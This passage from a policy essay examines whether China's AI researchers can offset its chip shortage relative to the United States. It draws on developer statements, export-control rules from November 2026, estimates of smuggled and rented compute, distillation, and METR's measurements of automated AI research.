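Under this formula, having twice as many researchers would not keep China ahead for long. Suppose China has twice as many human researchers as the United States, equally good AI and one seventh of the compute to run it on. Once American AI systems do about 1.2 times as much research as America's human researchers, the two countries have equal research labour. If the systems do ten times as much, the United States has more than three times China's total.

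AI isn't yet a full replacement for a researcher. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that models can complete half the time. In its original tests, this task length doubled every four months. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added longer and more open-ended tasks in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) and found that some abilities were still improving exponentially. Models did much worse on work that called for judgement. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

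Even partial automation may already be speeding up the leading companies. METR estimated that Anthropic's progress on a set of benchmarks had become 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 (EconoTimes, *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025*, 2026). METR thought AI had probably caused much of the increase but had no decisive evidence.

China's researchers remain valuable as long as some of the research needs people. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) points out that if AI can do only part of the research process, a shortage of people to do the rest limits what additional AI workers can achieve. A country with many people able to choose research directions and judge results would then still have an advantage. DeepSeek's savings in inference also help, because they let the same chips run more AI researchers. But those AI researchers need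 chips to test their ideas, so a developer short of compute has to choose between running more of them and running more of their experiments.

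## Where the shortage of chips still limits Chinese developers

Chinese developers openly say they are short of compute, and the shortage seems to hurt them most in their largest training runs. Their models have still stayed within about a year of the best American ones. Good researchers have helped, but so have smuggled chips, computing power rented abroad, and distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. Nobody has measured how much each contributes.

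### What the developers say

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told the Chinese outlet Waves in July 2024 that the company's problem was the embargo on advanced chips and had never been money. DeepSeek's later success did not end the shortage. *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) attributes the model's weaker knowledge of the world, compared with its leading American rivals, to "fewer total training FLOPs", meaning less computation. When DeepSeek launched V4 in April 2026, it charged up to 12 times as much for the Pro version as for the smaller Flash version. It blamed "constraints in high-end compute capacity", according to Geo News (2026).

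Much richer companies have the same complaint. In January 2026 Justin Lin, then the technical lead of Alibaba's Qwen models, told a conference in Beijing that serving customers took up most of his team's compute, while OpenAI could devote much of its own to next-generation research. In August Tang Daosheng, who runs Tencent's cloud business, wrote in a company magazine that a severe shortage of compute had slowed both model training and products, according to Zheng (2026) in *腾讯高管回应“腾讯做AI慢了”质疑*.

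Tang was answering critics who thought Tencent had been slow at AI, and a chip shortage is easier to admit than poor decisions. But Tencent doesn't seem to lack money. Its capital spending in the third quarter of 2026 was 81.4 billion yuan ($12.2 billion), more than six times the figure a year earlier (Ganglani, 2026, *Alibaba and Tencent put their faith in Chinese chips*).

### How large the gap is

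In November 2026 the China analyst Dan Wang estimated, in Freedom Frequency's *America and China*, that the United States had roughly seven times as much compute as China and that the best American models were six to nine months ahead. Wang doesn't explain how he arrived at either number. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, had compared test scores in January and found that Chinese models had been seven months behind on average since 2023. DeepSeek's own estimate for V4 is shorter, at three to six months, but covers only reasoning.

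A sevenfold shortage of compute is roughly consistent with a lag of six to nine months. If American developers triple their physical compute every year, about the rate at which Patel said Nvidia's supply was growing, and better algorithms triple what everyone gets from each chip, American effective compute grows ninefold a year. A country with one seventh as much compute and the same algorithms would be ln 7 ÷ ln 9 ≈ 0.89 years behind, or about 11 months. If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of two to six a year, the range in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the lag is between 13 and 8 months.

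On these figures, Chinese models might be as much as seven months closer to the American frontier than expected from their chips alone, or no closer. Talent, distillation and every other advantage together account for that difference. The calculation assumes that each country's best developers have chips in proportion to the national totals, and that the ratio between the two countries is steady, though Wang thinks it is getting worse for China.

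### Experiments, training runs and inference

The shortage's effect on research experiments is the hardest to see from outside. Lin's remark suggests that Qwen's researchers had only the computing power left over from serving customers. Small experiments like many of those Barnett traced should still be possible, so the shortage is more likely to prevent large trials of methods whose benefits appear only at large scale.

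DeepSeek's papers show more clearly what large training runs achieve. V4-Flash and V4-Pro were trained on almost the same amount of text, but Pro is the larger model and took nearly four times as much compute to train. At their highest effort settings, the two scored similarly on a programming test, Flash at 91.6 per cent and Pro at 93.5. On a test of factual recall, Flash scored only 34.1 per cent and Pro 57.9, a difference that *DeepSeek-V4* attributes to Pro's size. Clever training can evidently make a small model reason well, but it does much less to help the model remember facts.

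Scale doesn't fully explain even the differences in knowledge. On the same factual test, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 75.6 per cent, but V4-Pro beat both GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. Later in the year, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* reported that its small model matched the best American models on standard tests of office and coding work but trailed "giant models" on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge.

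The evidence on inference is more mixed. V4-Pro cost $3.48 per million output tokens at launch, against $25 to $30 for the leading American models, and DeepSeek expected to cut the price once Huawei produced more of its new Ascend 950 chips. Other Chinese developers were raising prices and ending unlimited subscriptions, but Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic had also raised prices and rationed use. Demand exceeded supply in both countries. In May DeepSeek made a 75 per cent discount on V4-Pro permanent, according to Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek to Make 75% Discount on Flagship V4-Pro AI Model Permanent*, although it had not expected Huawei's new chips to arrive in quantity until the second half of the year.

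Tencent now says Chinese chips can handle its inference. James Mitchell, its chief strategy officer, told analysts in November that the work needed a "surprisingly limited number" of them, and its president, Martin Lau, said this was particularly true of the company's smaller models. If other developers achieve similar efficiency, they could save their scarce Nvidia chips for training.

### The November 2026 rule

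Chinese companies have relieved part of the shortage by renting chips in data centres abroad. Hutong Research, a Chinese advisory firm, estimates that these centres supply about 30 per cent of the companies' AI compute (cited in Kok, Yew and Ng, 2026, *Jensen Huang is back*). The Institute for Progress, a Washington think-tank, had expected this rented compute to grow from the equivalent of one million H100s at the end of 2026 to 2.8 million a year later.

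On 16 November 2026 the US government moved to restrict Chinese companies' remote access to advanced chips. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect three days later. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre anywhere in the world if the supplier knows it will provide "a significant volume of computing power" to companies with headquarters or a parent in China. Officials will decide applications case by case. Centres that already serve such companies have until 17 February 2027 to obtain a licence or face restrictions on future exports. The requirement doesn't cover the systems that shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

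The rule also requires a licence for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand or Brazil, unless the recipient is an American company. Another part makes it harder for Chinese chip designers to use advanced factories abroad.

Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) gives the threshold for "significant" as 12 million units of total processing performance, the US government's measure of chip power. This equals about 760 H100s, and linked data centres count together. DeepSeek trained V3 on 2,048 chips of similar power, nearly three times the limit. The rule therefore allows most small experiments but covers large training runs and inference for many users.

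Tencent and Alibaba both reported earnings that week. Lau said that Tencent's next Hunyuan model would take longer to train and that the rule "sets everyone back in China". Alibaba's chief executive, Eddie Wu, said cloud revenue growth, which had just reached 53 per cent, could slow to 30 to 45 per cent before recovering by 2028. Caixin reported that the company may also lower its target of more than 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity by 2032. Bankers paused work on a $480 million loan for Nvidia chips at a Malaysian data centre that would serve ByteDance, TikTok's owner. At least two of Nvidia's server partners suspended deliveries to South-east Asia.

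If Wang's estimate includes the compute that Chinese companies rent, losing all of it would raise the American advantage from sevenfold to tenfold. If effective compute grows ninefold a year, that would add about two months to China's lag. Losing the expected growth in rented compute would matter more, because it would deprive Chinese companies of another 1.8 million H100-equivalents by the end of 2027.

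These are forecasts, and the executives made theirs within days of the announcement. Washington may grant licences, and developers may adapt. The technology outlet TMTPost (2026) reported that Lau also said Tencent's computing efficiency was improving quickly every year. Yicai Global's *Tencent’s Hunyuan AI Aims to Develop Bigger Next-Gen Models* (2026) reported the following week that Tencent's researchers still planned a much bigger next model. The first real evidence will come from models that Chinese companies train in 2027. Even then, if the lag holds steady, the reason could be better Chinese chips as well as better researchers.

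Benjamin Ho, an analyst at Maybank, told Kok and colleagues that start-ups such as Moonshot and MiniMax were the most vulnerable because they would have to rent computing power from rivals. Alibaba and Tencent invested early in their own data centres. If talent could easily replace chips, companies whose main asset is their researchers should be among the safest.

### Plenty of electricity, too few chips

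Huang's premise that cheap energy and large numbers of older chips can cover the shortfall is half right. By Wang's figures, China has added nearly 2,000 gigawatts of generating capacity since 2020, compared with about 200 in the United States. China is also building 39 nuclear plants.

Huawei makes up for weaker chips by using more of them, along with more electricity. Its CloudMatrix 384 system links 384 Ascend chips. The chip research firm SemiAnalysis estimated in April 2025 that the system could do nearly twice as much arithmetic as Nvidia's 72-chip rack while using about four times the power. China has enough electricity for this, but its factories also have to make more than five times as many chips for each system.

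Those factories have little capacity to spare. China's top chip maker, SMIC, is running at 98 per cent of capacity, and buyers such as DeepSeek face waits of more than a year for the latest chips, according to Ho. US controls on chip-making equipment have slowed Huawei's efforts to expand production. AI chips also need high-bandwidth memory, which holds a model's numbers close to the processor, and its price rose more than sixfold in the six months to May 2026. Nvidia supplied 55 per cent of China's AI chip market in 2025, so domestic makers would have to more than double their output to replace it. Cheaper electricity can't make up for the shortage as long as chips are the main limit on developers.

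The controls may eventually ease the chip shortage by giving Chinese chip makers more customers and money. Lau expects them to "speed up" the domestic industry. Wu says that Alibaba's chip division, T-Head, is ahead of schedule and that its current chips can already train very large models, with production due to increase in 2027 or 2028. Alibaba plans to list T-Head in Hong Kong, so Wu has a reason to sound confident. Wang thinks Chinese chips are at least a decade from approaching the best American ones. Both could be right, because a chip can train large models and still be far behind Nvidia's.

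Beijing's behaviour also gives a reason to doubt the critics. The 600,000 H200s it held up in Hong Kong have about the same arithmetic power as 600,000 H100s. If one million H100-equivalents abroad are 30 per cent of Chinese firms' compute, the total is about 3.3 million, and Beijing was holding back the equivalent of nearly a fifth of that. A government that thought its developers were desperate for compute would probably have let the chips in. But the developers don't make that decision, and Beijing may value independence from American suppliers more than faster progress now.

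### Other explanations for Chinese success

Chinese developers did well in 2026 despite the chip shortage. Moonshot's Kimi K3 came close enough to the best American models to unsettle investors in Nvidia. In July AFP reported that AI systems from Huawei and the social media company Xiaohongshu had scored 100 per cent on that year's International Mathematical Olympiad.

The best evidence that talented researchers can get more out of their chips is probably V4.1-Flash, which DeepSeek released five months after V4. Before the final stages of training, the new model roughly equalled V4-Pro in knowledge, reasoning and coding with a quarter of the active parameters. By the same rule of thumb as for V3, training it took about 4.3 × 10^24 operations, less than half as many as V4-Pro.

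Other successes depended on using more compute. The version of V3.2 that reached gold-medal standard at the mathematics olympiad was a "high-compute variant". V4 got full marks on the 2025 Putnam, a difficult American university mathematics competition, when allowed much more compute than usual. Even for V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek reports no new algorithms in the later stage of training. It credits better data and practice tasks, which it produced automatically and in growing quantities.

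Chinese developers have also used chips that Washington restricts. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) estimates that more than 1.5 gigawatts' worth of restricted Nvidia chips have reached China. An H100 needs about 1.4 kilowatts, including its server and cooling, so 1.5 gigawatts could run roughly a million of them. This is about as much compute as the Institute for Progress thought Chinese companies were renting abroad. The smuggling estimate comes from SemiAnalysis, which sells data on the chip trade, and relies partly on public trade statistics that also include ordinary servers. If the true figure is at least half that, smuggling has been a major source of supply.

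Distillation lets a developer benefit from compute that someone else paid for. After an American company spends heavily to build a good model, a Chinese company can train its own model on the American model's answers at much lower cost. On 8 September 2026 three US security agencies accused six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of doing this on an "industrial" scale. Distillation is common and not in itself illegal, although OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models.

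Reuters described the dispute over distillation in *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals* (2026). In talks with the Americans in July, Chinese officials reportedly defended it as a standard technique. An unnamed US official said Washington saw it as the main reason Chinese models had narrowed the gap, while two people familiar with Chinese developers called it one factor among several. The official has an interest in justifying tighter restrictions, and people close to the developers have reason to play the practice down, but neither side denies that it helps. Distillation also takes skill, so its use doesn't rule out talent as a reason for the progress. However, it works best for a developer that is following a stronger model, and it can't by itself explain how that developer would overtake.

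These explanations weaken the talent thesis because they mean that Chinese researchers have never had to compete under fully enforced controls. They also make it harder for critics to estimate the effect of tighter controls. Closing off smuggled and rented chips should widen the gap if those chips account for much of China's progress, but the effect should be smaller if researchers account for more of it.

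### Compute as a reason to work in America

The supply of compute affects where researchers go, though the talent thesis treats researchers as something China has and compute as something it lacks. Wang argues that American laboratories attract many researchers from China with better pay, talented colleagues and access to far more compute. A researcher who wants to test an idea on a very large model can do so in only a few places, most of them in the United States.

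Wang offers no survey of why researchers choose to work where they do, and the influence of access to chips is hard to separate from that of salaries. Access to chips is not decisive for everyone, since DeepSeek built its models mostly with people who stayed in China, and Moonshot's founder returned there after a doctorate in America. But if it does influence many researchers, China's supply of talent depends partly on its supply of chips. Selling China more chips would then both make its laboratories' present staff more productive and give Chinese researchers in America less reason to stay there.
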